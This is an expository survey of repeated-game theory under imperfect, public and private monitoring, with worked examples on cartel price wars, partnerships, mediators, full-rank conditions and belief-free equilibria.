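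### Short wars or rare ones

With a noisy signal, players do carry out their punishments, so their length matters a great deal. The table shows what happens in the example with q = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 if every bad signal starts a war.

| Length of the war | Average payoff if nobody cheats | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.82 | No |
| 2 rounds | 1.67 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 1.03 | Yes |
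| Forever | 0.18 | Yes |

Grim trigger works perfectly when players see actions, but here it destroys about nine-tenths of the value of cooperation. The first bad signal arrives after ten rounds on average, while a player with δ = 0.99 expects the game to last 100. The ideal punishment lasts between one and two rounds on average. The players can achieve it by fighting for one round after a bad signal and using a public lottery to add a second round with probability 0.45, which gives them a payoff of 1.75.

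The players get the same expected payoff, and deter cheating equally well, whether they start a brief war after every bad signal or use a lottery to ignore most bad signals and start a permanent war after the rest. At δ = 0.99, a 1.4% chance of permanent war after each bad signal is enough.

The two methods stop being equivalent when the signal can take many values. The players then don't need a lottery to decide which bad signals to ignore, because they can ignore the least suspicious ones. Suppose the price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 10 if both firms cooperate and 9 if one cheats. With π = 2, g = 1 and a war worth 0, the trigger price has the following effects.

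| Trigger price | Chance of war if both cooperate | Chance of war if one cheats | Best average payoff | Length of war, for very patient firms | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.9% | 50% | 1.54 | 2 rounds | δ ≥ 0.66 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 1.83 | 4 rounds | δ ≥ 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1.94 | 24 rounds | δ ≥ 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 1.98 | 384 rounds | δ ≥ 0.997 |

A price below 9 is about three times as likely after cheating as under cooperation, but a price below 7 is 17 times as likely. With a lower trigger price, firms therefore punish on much better evidence and lose less profit to false alarms. But the price rarely falls below a lower trigger in any given round, even after cheating, so the few price wars have to be very long to deter it. Firms with δ = 0.85 can't set the trigger as low as 7, because even a permanent price war would not deter cheating.

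For the same reason, firms that can choose among many triggers should use the harshest punishment available and keep the set of prices that triggers it small. With a softer punishment, they would also have to punish on weaker evidence. Abreu and colleagues prove in the 1990 paper that players can always use continuation payoffs at the extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs, a property known as "bang-bang". Under certain conditions, efficient equilibria *must* use them.

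*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that a best symmetric equilibrium for Green and Porter's cartel needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. After each cooperative round, the price determines whether the firms start the best equilibrium again or switch to the worst one. During a price war, the price also determines whether they keep fighting or return to cooperation. The war therefore has no fixed length, and the worst equilibrium may be harsher than the Cournot outcome that Green and Porter's firms fall back on.

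The bottom rows of the table are only a rough guide, because they assume that firms know how likely the price is to fall three or four standard deviations below its average. Few real firms have the data to estimate this. If they underestimate how often demand collapses, they will start a 384-round price war much sooner than they planned.

### Agreeing to cooperate less

Players can also lower the temptation to deviate instead of changing the punishment. Green and Porter cite Porter's finding that a cartel with the best trigger price and price-war length produces more than a monopoly would, even in normal times. It gives up some profit in those times to have fewer or shorter price wars.

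In the cartel example, raising each firm's output from 3 to 3.2 lowers its profit from 18 to 17.92. The most a firm can gain by cheating falls much further, from 2.25 to 1.44. If false alarms cost a quarter of the temptation, as in the example with q = 0.5, the average payoff rises from 17.44 to 17.56. An output of 3.5 would be too cautious, because the lower profit would outweigh the saving and the average would be 17.36. (In practice the saving is somewhat smaller, since a firm tempted to cheat by less would also move the price by less.)

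Profit is flat near its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum lowers profit very little while steadily reducing the temptation to deviate. Patient firms would have no reason to take this step under action monitoring.

### A partnership that patience cannot fix

When the price has a bell-shaped distribution, very patient firms can bring their losses from false alarms close to zero. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two partners who cannot do this even when they are very patient. Each partner i secretly chooses an effort aᵢ. Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or with certainty if the sum is above 1. Each partner receives 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and partner i's effort costs her kaᵢ². The only thing both see is whether the project succeeded.

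With k = 2.8, the main possibilities are as follows.

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Efficient outcome | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |

A partner works too little in a single round because she bears the whole cost of her effort and receives only half of the benefit. To make her choose a higher effort a, the future has to supply the missing incentive. An extra unit of effort costs her 2ka and earns her 1 immediately, so a failure has to cost her 2ka − 1 in future payoffs, measured in today's units. Failures happen with probability 1 − 2a even if both partners do as they agreed. Each partner's average payoff is therefore

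2a − ka² − (1 − 2a)(2ka − 1) = 1 − 2ka + 3ka².

At the efficient effort the payoff is only 0.071, far less than the partners would earn without any agreement, because the project fails 29% of the time through bad luck and each failure costs them a full unit. The payoff is U-shaped in effort, so the best choice is at one end of the range, either the one-round equilibrium or an effort of 1/2 each.

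If both partners put in effort 1/2, success is certain, so a failure means that someone has slacked. If δ is at least about 0.98, they can threaten to return to the one-round equilibrium forever after a failure, and they never have to carry out the threat. But they work harder than is worthwhile, which lowers their payoff from 0.357 to 0.300.

Radner and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1, no equilibrium gives the partners more than 0.300 on average. For k between about 2.79 and 3, a straight line separates all equilibrium payoffs from all efficient ones, so the partners cannot reach efficiency even by dividing the proceeds unequally. If they do not discount the future, however, they can reach every efficient payoff that is better for both than the one-round equilibrium. The best equilibrium payoff therefore jumps when δ reaches 1, and results about infinitely patient players may not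 hold for very patient ones.

In Radner's model of a principal and an agent, by contrast, patience was enough to get close to efficiency. Radner and colleagues attribute the difference to who needs incentives. If only the agent's effort is hidden, the principal can reward him after a success out of her own payoff and take the reward back after a failure, so nothing is wasted. If both partners' efforts are hidden, both have to gain from a success and lose from a failure, so their average payoff must be far enough below the efficient level to leave room for both rewards.

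Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, trace the partners' problem to the signal, which has only two values although each partner has many possible efforts. The chance of failure rises by the same amount if either partner works a little less, so a failure gives no evidence about which of them was responsible. They attribute the cartel models' inefficiency, which disappears once firms may use asymmetric strategies, to the assumption that firms treat each other symmetrically.

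Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, give a simpler version with two actions, work and shirk. The partners share an output of 12, which they obtain with probability 5/6 if both work, 1/2 if one does and 1/6 if neither does. After subtracting the cost of effort, both earn 1 if they work, and a partner who shirks alone earns 2. Here π = 1, g = 1, p = 1/6 and q = 1/2, so the formula gives each partner 1/2. After a failure, both partners must be punished enough to deter shirking, which limits their total payoff to 1 instead of 2. If only one were punished, the other would have no reason to work.

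Ben-Porath and Kahneman then let each partner give up some payoff to see what the other did. Even if each look greatly reduces a partner's payoff, patient partners can get close to 1 each by checking rarely, at random times, and announcing what they saw.

A richer public signal can also solve the problem without any checks. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that the folk theorem holds for patient players when each player's deviations change the signal's probabilities in a different way. The players can then shift payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of destroying them. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's (2007) model of a cartel whose firms see each other's sales but not prices, symmetric price wars cannot sustain collusion, but payments between firms can.

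## What happens when players can see that someone deviated but not who?

In a three-player game, an honest player who detects a deviation has two suspects.

Not knowing who deviated sometimes makes no difference. Suppose three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a common project, and every payment yields 0.6 to each of the three. If all pay, each earns 0.8. If one holds back, she earns 1.2 and the others earn 0.2. A player who sees only his own payoff of 0.2 knows that somebody held back but not which of the other two. The players can still punish her by all stopping their payments. Each then earns 0, and nobody wants to resume paying alone, since a payment costs 1 and returns 0.6. The players can sustain full payment if δ ≥ (1.2 − 0.8)/(1.2 − 0) = 1/3, the same condition as under action monitoring.

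The culprit's name matters when no punishment hurts every suspect at once.

### When everyone sees every payoff

In the games Tomala studies in his 1999 paper, everyone sees every player's payoff and so notices any profitable deviation. In the common project, players could also tell who held back, because only she would earn 1.2. In other games, several players could have caused the same change in payoffs, so Tomala directs the punishment at the whole set of possible deviators.

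The following game, which is not from the literature, illustrates what can be lost when players cannot tell who deviated. Two tenants share a flat, and the landlady pays for the heating. If either tenant turns it on, both are warm. The landlady can let both stay or lock one of them out for the round, in which case the other heats the flat. Payoffs are listed in the order tenant 1, tenant 2, landlady.

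| | Both tenants leave the heating off | At least one turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| **She lets both stay** | 0, 0, 5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **She locks out tenant 1** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **She locks out tenant 2** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

In a game between two tenants and their landlady, with her payoff listed last, infinitely patient players can sustain (0, 0, 5) if they observe actions, because the landlady can lock out whichever tenant touched the heating. If they observe only payoffs, they see (1, 1, 0) whichever tenant touched it, so she can't tell whom to lock out.

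Suppose that tenant 1 turns on the heating in every round, or that tenant 2 does. Everyone sees the same payoffs in both cases, so the landlady responds in the same way. She lets both tenants stay in a share s of the rounds, locks out tenant 1 in a share m₁ and locks out tenant 2 in a share m₂. Tenant 1 earns s + m₂ if he is the one heating, and tenant 2 earns s + m₁ if he is. These add up to 1 + s, which is at least 1, so if an agreement gives the tenants less than 1 between them, at least one of them is better off cheating.

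This excludes (0, 0, 5), although it is strongly efficient and individually rational. The landlady can get at most 2.5, by allowing the heating in half of the rounds, which gives each tenant 1/2. If the flat is warm in any other round, she tosses a coin in every later round to decide whom to lock out, so the guilty tenant averages 1/2, whichever one he is. Two patient players who see their own payoffs can sustain every strongly efficient, individually rational payoff, but three players may not be able to, even if everyone sees all the payoffs.

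### Punishing a player without knowing her name

In the voting game from the first section, players also can't tell who deviated, but they can still punish the deviator. Renault and colleagues study this game with any odd number of players, where everyone on the less popular side earns 1. Every player's vote has the same effect on the announced majority.

Agreements under which no one wins the prize are the hardest to sustain. If all three players agree to vote A, each earns 0. A player who secretly votes B instead earns 1 every time, and the announced majority is still A. The other two can detect the deviation only if they sometimes vote B themselves, so that her vote can change the majority.

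In 2005, Renault and colleagues proved a folk theorem for players who don't discount the future. In their proof, the players run a statistical test on the announcements. If the announcements fail the test, each player repeats her votes from the rounds with an unexpected result. The honest players were probably split evenly between the two sides in those rounds, so when they repeat those votes, the deviator ends up in the majority whichever side she picks.

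With discounting, an equilibrium can be built by adding one round at a time. Suppose that δ = 0.99 and that three players already have an equilibrium worth 0.3 to each. In a new first round, player 3 votes A, and players 1 and 2 each vote B with probability 3.3%. If A wins, the players continue with the old equilibrium. If B wins, each player repeats her vote forever.

- Player 1 earns nothing now if she votes A, and 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 in total. If she votes B, she is probably alone and gets 0.01 + 0.297 = 0.307. But 3.3% of the time player 2 has also voted B, and the two of them sit in the majority forever and earn 0. On average this is 0.297 again, so she is willing to mix. The same holds for player 2.
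- Player 3 gets about 0.298 by voting A. If she votes B, exactly one of the others also does so about 6.3% of the time. The two honest players then stay on opposite sides forever, and she earns 0 whichever side she joins. Her average falls to 0.288.

The players never learn who caused the B, and they don't need to. The new equilibrium gives each player slightly less than 0.3, and adding more rounds lowers the payoffs further.

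Players who used only the announcements could not continue this way, because their total payoff can never fall below 1/3 of a euro, however many of them there are.

### When the only witnesses are suspects

A player who reports a deviation may be lying. Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, give an example in which only player 3 receives a signal, which is u if player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L, and v otherwise. If the mediator recommends T and L and player 3 reports v, then player 1 deviated, player 2 deviated, or player 3 lied. The mediator can't tell which, so he has to make sure that none of the three gains.

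In a 2011 example by Renault and Tomala, players 1 and 2 see each other's moves, while player 3 sees nothing and always earns 0. The table shows the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays W | Player 3 plays M | Player 3 plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T, L** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **T, R** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **B, L** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **B, R** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

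Player 3 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing M, or player 2 to 0 by playing E. Both minmax payoffs are therefore 0, and under action monitoring patient players can sustain every feasible payoff, meaning all nonnegative x₁ and x₂ that add up to at most 3. But M gives player 2 a payoff of 2, and E gives player 1 a payoff of 2, so punishing one suspect rewards the other.

Now let a mediator collect reports from players 1 and 2, and compare two ways of cheating:

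1. Player 1 always plays B and always reports that player 2 played R.
2. Player 2 always plays R and always reports that player 1 played B.

In both cases the mediator hears player 1 accuse player 2 of R and player 2 accuse player 1 of B. One of them is telling the truth, but he doesn't know which, so he gives player 3 the same recommendations either way. Let w, m and e be the shares of rounds in which player 3 plays W, M and E. Player 1 earns at least w + 2e by cheating, because B pays at least 1 against W. Player 2 earns at least w + 2m. The sum is at least 2(w + m + e) = 2. In equilibrium neither may gain by cheating, so

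x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

With the mediator, players can sustain every feasible payoff that meets this condition. If the reports ever contradict the recommendations, player 3 from then on plays M with a fixed probability and E otherwise. To protect the payoff (0.5, 2), he can play M with probability 80%, which leaves player 1 with 0.4 and player 2 with 1.6. He cannot protect (0.8, 0.8), because he would have to play M with a probability of at least 60% to deter player 1 and at most 40% to deter player 2.

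If nobody observed anything, only payoffs with a total of exactly 2 would remain. Letting the two suspects watch each other adds payoffs with totals between 2 and 3, including the efficient ones, but none with totals below 2. A second witness would make it possible to tell which suspect deviated. Renault and Tomala show that, with deterministic signals, the mediator can always tell two players' deviations apart if at least two others see each player's actions.

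### Joint rationality

Renault and Tomala's 2004 paper turns this reasoning into a general condition, joint rationality. Like individual rationality, it sets a minimum payoff for each player, but it also sets minimums for weighted sums of payoffs, because the mediator may have to deter several suspects with one punishment.

The condition uses sets of *similar* deviations. Such a set contains one deviation for each suspect, covering both what she plays and what she reports. The deviations are similar if the mediator receives reports with the same probabilities whichever suspect carries out hers, whatever he has recommended. Give each suspect i a weight qᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The punishment level is

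l(q) = min over the mediator's recommendations of (max over similar deviations of Σ qᵢ × i's payoff when i is the deviator).

A payoff x is jointly rational if Σ qᵢxᵢ ≥ l(q) for every choice of weights.

If all the weight is on one player, l(q) is her minmax payoff against opponents who can coordinate their lotteries, so jointly rational payoffs are always individually rational. With two players, joint rationality requires nothing beyond individual rationality, because each can minmax the other at the same time. In the example with W, M and E, weights of 1/2 on players 1 and 2 give l(q) = 1, so the condition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

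The definition has to include deviations that mix actions. In one example from the 2004 paper, player 3 has two ordinary actions and sees one of two signals, u or v. If player 1 deviates to a single action, the signal is the same under both of player 3's actions. If player 2 does, the signal is u under one and v under the other. Player 3 could tell who deviated by varying his action. But if either player chooses between two deviations with equal probability, u and v are equally likely whichever action player 3 takes, so he can't tell who deviated.

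The punishment sometimes has to respond to what happens while it is under way. In another example, the mediator again sees u or v and chooses between two punishments. If player 1 is the culprit, she earns 1 only in rounds with u and the second punishment. If player 2 is the culprit, he earns 1 only in rounds with v and the first punishment. If the mediator chooses by tossing a fair coin each round, the culprit can average 1/2 per round, player 1 by always producing u or player 2 by always producing v.

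The mediator does better by tracking z, the share of rounds with u, and using the first punishment in about the same share of rounds. If player 1 or player 2 deviated, that player then earns about z(1 − z) on average, which is at most 1/4. The payoff (1/4, 1/4) is therefore sustainable, even though no fixed lottery could sustain it. The general condition in this game is √x₁ + √x₂ ≥ 1, so the set of sustainable payoffs has a curved edge, which never happens with two players.

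### The theorem with a mediator, and what it implies without one

Renault and Tomala prove that, for any number of players and any signals, the payoffs patient players can sustain with a mediator are exactly the feasible payoffs that are robust to undetectable deviations and jointly rational.

The first condition also applies with two players. The second is necessary because, if a payoff isn't jointly rational, there is a group of suspects with similar deviations. The mediator responds to all of them in the same way, so at least one gains by using her deviation in every round. Constructing a punishment that works against every suspect at once is harder. Renault and Tomala do this by studying a two-player game between the mediator and a cheater whose identity only she knows.

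The theorem also limits what players can achieve without a mediator. A mediator may stay silent, so every equilibrium without one is also an equilibrium with one, and its payoff must lie in the set. In 2011, Renault and Tomala extended the bound to finitely repeated games and to games with any discount factor. The proof carries over because the cheater follows the same rule in every round, so her deviation raises her average payoff whatever the weights on early and late rounds.

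The bound isn't always reached. In the prisoner's dilemma from the second section in which player 1 sees nothing, the bound includes (3, 3), but without a mediator the players can sustain only (1, 1). In 2011, Renault and Tomala knew of only one non-trivial kind of signal for which anyone had determined the equilibrium payoffs without a mediator for any number of players and any payoff function. This kind of signal tells everyone which group each player's action belongs to.

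### Telling suspects apart by statistics

Most economic applications have players who discount the future, a noisy public signal and no mediator. Fudenberg and colleagues' 1994 folk theorem covers this case. Its central requirement is that there are action profiles from which no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

Whether the public signals can reveal who deviated depends on a table of their probabilities, with one row for each action a player might take while the others keep to the agreement. The agreed profile has *individual full rank* for a player if her rows are linearly independent, so that she can't reproduce the signal probabilities of one action by mixing others. It has *pairwise full rank* for two players if their combined rows have the highest possible rank. At a pure profile, the row in which both keep the agreement appears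 in both players' lists, so if they have A and B actions, that rank is A + B − 1.

Suppose two partners can each work or shirk, and their customers publicly rate each order as good, late or faulty. Partner 1 handles deliveries and partner 2 makes the product.

| | Good | Late | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

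Here the rank has to be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the determinant of the table must not be zero. It is

0.8 × (0.25 − 0.01) − 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.04) + 0.1 × (0.04 − 0.20) = 0.16,

so the profile passes. If shirking by partner 1 led to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and shirking by partner 2 to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the determinant would be zero. The ratings would look the same whether partner 2 shirked all the time or partner 1 shirked half the time.

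A rank of A + B − 1 requires at least that many signals. Two players with two actions each need three, and two players with ten actions each need 19. If customers reported only "good" or "bad", the three rows could not be independent. With enough signals, almost any choice of probabilities satisfies the condition. The number of signals needed doesn't depend on the number of players, because the condition compares two players at a time. A hundred players with two actions each could satisfy it with three signals, as long as any two of them shift the probabilities in different directions.

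### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

Suppose each partner earns 2 per round when both work and can gain 1 by shirking. If every late or faulty order counts as a bad signal, the false-alarm rate is p = 0.2 and the detection rate is q = 0.6. If a bad signal must also hurt both players, as in the previous section, the best payoff would be 2 − 0.2/(0.6 − 0.2) = 1.5 each.

With the ratings in the table, the partners can do better. After a late order, partner 1's future payoff falls by an amount worth 2.5 today, and partner 2's rises by the same amount. After a faulty order, the shift is reversed. If partner 1 shirks, she raises the chance of a late order by 0.4 and leaves the chance of a faulty one unchanged, so she loses 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average, which cancels her gain. The same is true of partner 2. If both work, late and faulty orders are equally likely, so the shifts cancel on average.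 A partner who works can still lose future payoff through bad luck, but the other partner gains the same amount, so their total doesn't change.

Shifting payoff between the partners can't deter both from shirking when the distribution of outcomes is the same whichever one shirks. Suppose it is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in either case. Any shift that takes payoff from partner 1 after a bad order gives the same amount to partner 2, who can make bad orders more likely by shirking. Since a shift that deters one partner encourages the other, the only way to deter both is to destroy some of the payoff.

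If the partners already earn the highest possible total, they may be able to shift payoffs between them only by doing something less efficient, so they aim for slightly less than the maximum. While they both work, they earn more than their target, and this surplus offsets the small losses that the shifts cause. Each shift is 2.5 × (1 − δ)/δ per round from then on, which is 0.28 for δ = 0.9 and 0.025 for δ = 0.99. The surplus is also proportional to 1 − δ. But if the target payoffs form a region with a smooth, curved edge, a short move along the edge causes a loss roughly proportional to the square of its length. As the players become more patient, the loss therefore shrinks much faster than the surplus, and they can move the target closer to the maximum.

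The partners may also need to trade at rates other than one for one, for example when they aim for a payoff that favours one of them. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a pure profile is enforceable and the signals distinguish between the deviations of any two players, the players can enforce it with shifts at any exchange rate. Songzi Du later pointed out a mistake in the proof, and Fudenberg and colleagues published a corrected one in an *Erratum*. The result did not change.

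The lowest payoffs the folk theorem can sustain depend on the punishment. According to *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog post that draws on a 1992 review by Pearce, one profile with pairwise full rank is enough if the threat is a return to an equilibrium of the stage game. Payoffs down to the minmax level can be sustained if every pure profile also has individual full rank. Punishers must carry out their part of the punishment, and this condition makes their deviations detectable.

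Organisations can sometimes create a signal that meets these conditions. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, study firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. In one version of their model, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L by disclosing itself. With five firms, G = 1 and L = 2, each earns 2 if all disclose, but any one could earn 4 by staying silent while the others disclose. Naghizadeh and Liu show that if a rating system publishes a noisy assessment of the firms' reports, the folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues applies.

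The full-rank conditions are sufficient for a folk theorem but not necessary. The voting game has only two public signals and fails the full-rank test for every pair of voters, yet a folk theorem holds for it.

### Actions and payoffs under the same test

Action monitoring always passes the test. Each action profile is its own signal, so every row has a single 1 in a different column, and players can identify a deviator in the same round.

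If everyone sees exact payoffs, each row also has a single 1, in the column for the list of payoffs that the profile produces. Two rows are the same if their profiles produce the same list. In the common project, the lists are (1.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 1.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 1.2), so players can identify the culprit from everyone's payoffs as well as they could from her action. In the tenants' flat, both culprits produce (1, 1, 0), so players cannot tell them apart however long they observe. When luck also affects payoffs, the rows may differ only slightly, which requires larger shifts. If shirking raised the chance of a late order by only 0.04 instead of 0.4, 25 would have to move from one partner to the other after each late order, instead of 2.5.

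## Can players coordinate punishment when each sees a different signal?

Suppose the firms in a cartel agree on a price, but each negotiates with its customers in private. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, they have no common market price to watch. Each firm sees only its own sales, which depend on its rivals' secret prices and on luck. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing such a cartel is a problem of information.

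A secret price cut pays only if it attracts customers, so firms in Stigler's model watch for customers who leave. Some customers leave for other reasons, so a firm becomes suspicious only if it loses unusually many and one rival gains unusually many of them. Stigler sets both limits at one standard deviation above the average, and both are exceeded by chance about 10% of the time. A rival can still cheat without arousing suspicion if it stays within the limits. With two firms and 100 buyers, 95% of whom normally return to their supplier, a cheater can raise its sales by 3.1% this way. With ten firms, it can take about 4.2% from each of nine rivals, or 38% in total, so large cartels are much harder to police.

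Stigler expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices truthfully. A government that opens sealed bids in public gives the firms action monitoring. In construction, by contrast, the large buyers keep changing, so a firm can't tell whether it has lost a customer to a price cut.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) describes the same problem from one seller's point of view. Accusing a rival too soon may set off a costly price war, so he waits to see whether his average sales over many weeks are lower than bad luck would explain. The more his sales normally vary, the longer he has to wait.

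Stigler expected cheating to stop once rivals detected it, because they would match the price cut. But firms don't know what evidence their rivals have seen, so a firm that has not cheated may mistake a rival's retaliation for cheating. Kandori's *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to this lack of common information.

### Why a trigger strategy unravels

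Suppose luck affects payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. In every round, each player has a good or a bad result. Her result is good with probability 0.9 if the other player cooperates and 0.1 if the other defects. A cooperator earns 3.375 after a good result and −0.375 after a bad one, while a defector earns 4.375 or 0.625. The average payoffs are the same as before. Each player learns only her own result from her payoff, and the two results are independent given the players' actions.

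Suppose both players plan to cooperate until they get a bad result and then defect forever. Player 1 gets a bad result in the first round. If player 2 is following the plan, he cooperated, so she knows she was unlucky. Whether he cooperates next depends on his own result, which was good with probability 0.9 regardless of hers. She therefore faces the same prospects after a bad result as after a good one, so if she prefers to cooperate after a good result, she also prefers to cooperate after a bad one. Player 2 can work this out, so he has no reason to fear punishment and defects in the first round.

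Hitoshi Matsushima generalized this argument. If signals are independent given the actions, and players use pure strategies that ignore irrelevant information, they play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round.

### When the signals almost agree

If signals are correlated, a player who sees a bad one can infer that the other player probably did too, but even a small chance of disagreement can undermine a trigger strategy. In the earlier example of two firms, the price is high with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. With δ = 0.95 and a price that both see correctly, they can cooperate until the first low price and then defect forever. Now suppose that each firm misreads the price one time in 100, independently of the other.

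A firm that reads its first low price starts defecting, and is 91% sure that its rival read the same. A high reading after that would be unlikely if both firms were defecting, so it suggests that the rival missed the low price and is still cooperating. The probability that the rival is still cooperating rises from 9% to 42% after one high reading, 83% after two and 96% after three. By then, the firm would do better to cooperate again, so it does not want to carry out the permanent punishment.

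In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002), George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that grim trigger often fails in this way even when the signals are arbitrarily close to public. When misreadings are rarer, the firm just needs more high readings to change its mind. Strategies that depend only on a limited number of recent signals are safer, because old disagreements stop mattering. Sugaya and Takahashi proved a broader result in *Coordination failure in repeated games with private monitoring* (2013). Under certain conditions, if an equilibrium based on public signals ever leaves the players with a coordination problem, where each wants to punish only if the other does, some small disturbance of this kind will break it.

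### Starting with some doubt

*Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi 1997) was the first paper to show that patient players can get close to full cooperation when signals are private but nearly accurate. Players randomize at the start, because a bad signal is informative only if the other player might really have defected.

In the example with independent results and δ = 0.5, each player secretly plays grim trigger with probability 74% and defects forever with probability 26%. After a good first result, she believes that the other player will cooperate in the next round with probability 87%, and after a bad one, with probability 22%. She prefers to cooperate when this probability is above 74% and to defect when it is below, so she now wants to cooperate after a good result and defect after a bad one.

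The players need this lottery only once, because from the second round on there is always a chance that the other player has had a bad result and started to punish. Even after a long run of good results, a player is only about 89% sure that the other will cooperate, and a single bad result reduces this to 42%.

The players average 2.17 each, compared with 3 under full cooperation and 1 with no cooperation. If results were accurate 99% of the time and δ were 0.35, they could start with grim trigger 96% of the time and average 2.87.

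More patience can break this equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, a player prefers to keep cooperating as long as the other player's chance of cooperating is above 19%, so she would forgive a bad result and the threat of punishment would disappear. Patient players can solve this by dividing the game into several separate ones, a device known as Ellison's trick. With δ = 0.933, for example, they can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, for ten games in all. The next round of each game is then ten rounds away, so its weight is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5.

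Sekiguchi's result requires an assumption about the payoffs, but Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, approximate full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect signals, including those with more than two players. Players act on their beliefs about what the others will do next. In these equilibria a single number describes that belief, but in most games a player would have to work out everything the others might have seen and how they would respond to it.

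### Keeping the other player indifferent

A player doesn't need to work out what the other has seen if it doesn't affect what they want to do. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other's private history. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) uses such strategies to show that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can sustain any feasible, individually rational payoff in that game.

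Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, gives a version that is easy to adapt to the present example. Each player cooperates in the first round and after every good result. After a bad result, she defects with probability β and cooperates otherwise. The players choose β to satisfy

1 = δ × 0.8 × β × 3.

The left side is a player's immediate gain from defecting, which is 1 whatever the other player does. The right side is her expected loss from his response. Defecting raises his chance of a bad result from 0.1 to 0.9, a bad result makes him defect next time with probability β, and his defection lowers her payoff by 3. With δ = 0.9, the two sides are equal when β is about 0.46. She is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, whatever he has seen, so she is willing to punish with the required probability.

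Her average payoff is the same whatever she does, so we can calculate it by assuming that she always cooperates. The other player then has a bad result by chance in 10% of rounds, and she averages 2.875. The formula for a noisy public signal gives the same loss of 0.125, from 0.1/(0.9 − 0.1). The loss is the same whether the players' results are independent, correlated or identical, because she only needs to know how her action changes his chance of a bad result.

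The table shows how the equilibrium depends on the accuracy of the signals.

| Probability that a result matches the other's action | β when δ = 0.9 | Average payoff | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 2.99 | δ ≥ 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 2.875 | δ ≥ 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 2.5 | δ ≥ 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 2.25 | δ ≥ 0.83 |
| 0.6 | None | None | Impossible |

With an accuracy of 0.6, even certain punishment in the next round would reduce a defector's expected payoff by only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less than her gain of 1 from defecting.

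Players can also use this method to reach unequal payoffs. Olszewski lets one player defect freely in a fixed share of rounds and uses that player's choices in the remaining rounds to give the other player incentives.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, find that in most other games these equilibria can't produce a full folk theorem, even as the noise disappears, because every action a player might have to use in a round must be optimal for her. If these actions include a punishment, she can't earn more in that round than the punishment would earn her against the other player's most favourable action. This limit doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where punishing a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 and cooperating with him gives 3. In a game where punishing always gives the punisher 0 or less, she could earn no more than 0 in such a round.

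### Reviews in blocks

Players need to be indifferent only at certain times. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski (2006) divided the game into blocks and gave each player two strategies for a block, one generous to the other player and one harsh. At the start of each block, both are optimal for her whatever has happened, so she can choose between them according to how the other player behaved in the last block. Within a block, the players rely on almost perfect signals, which let each be nearly certain of what the other saw. Hörner and Olszewski used this construction to prove the folk theorem for almost perfect private signals, and in 2009 they proved one for almost public signals.

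Kandori wrote in 2002 that whether the folk theorem holds for private signals in general was among the "best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) proves that it does for two players and almost every signal distribution, if each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither explicit messages nor a public lottery. An earlier version (2011) covers any number of players, provided that the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With two players and two actions each, six signals per player are enough for the proof.

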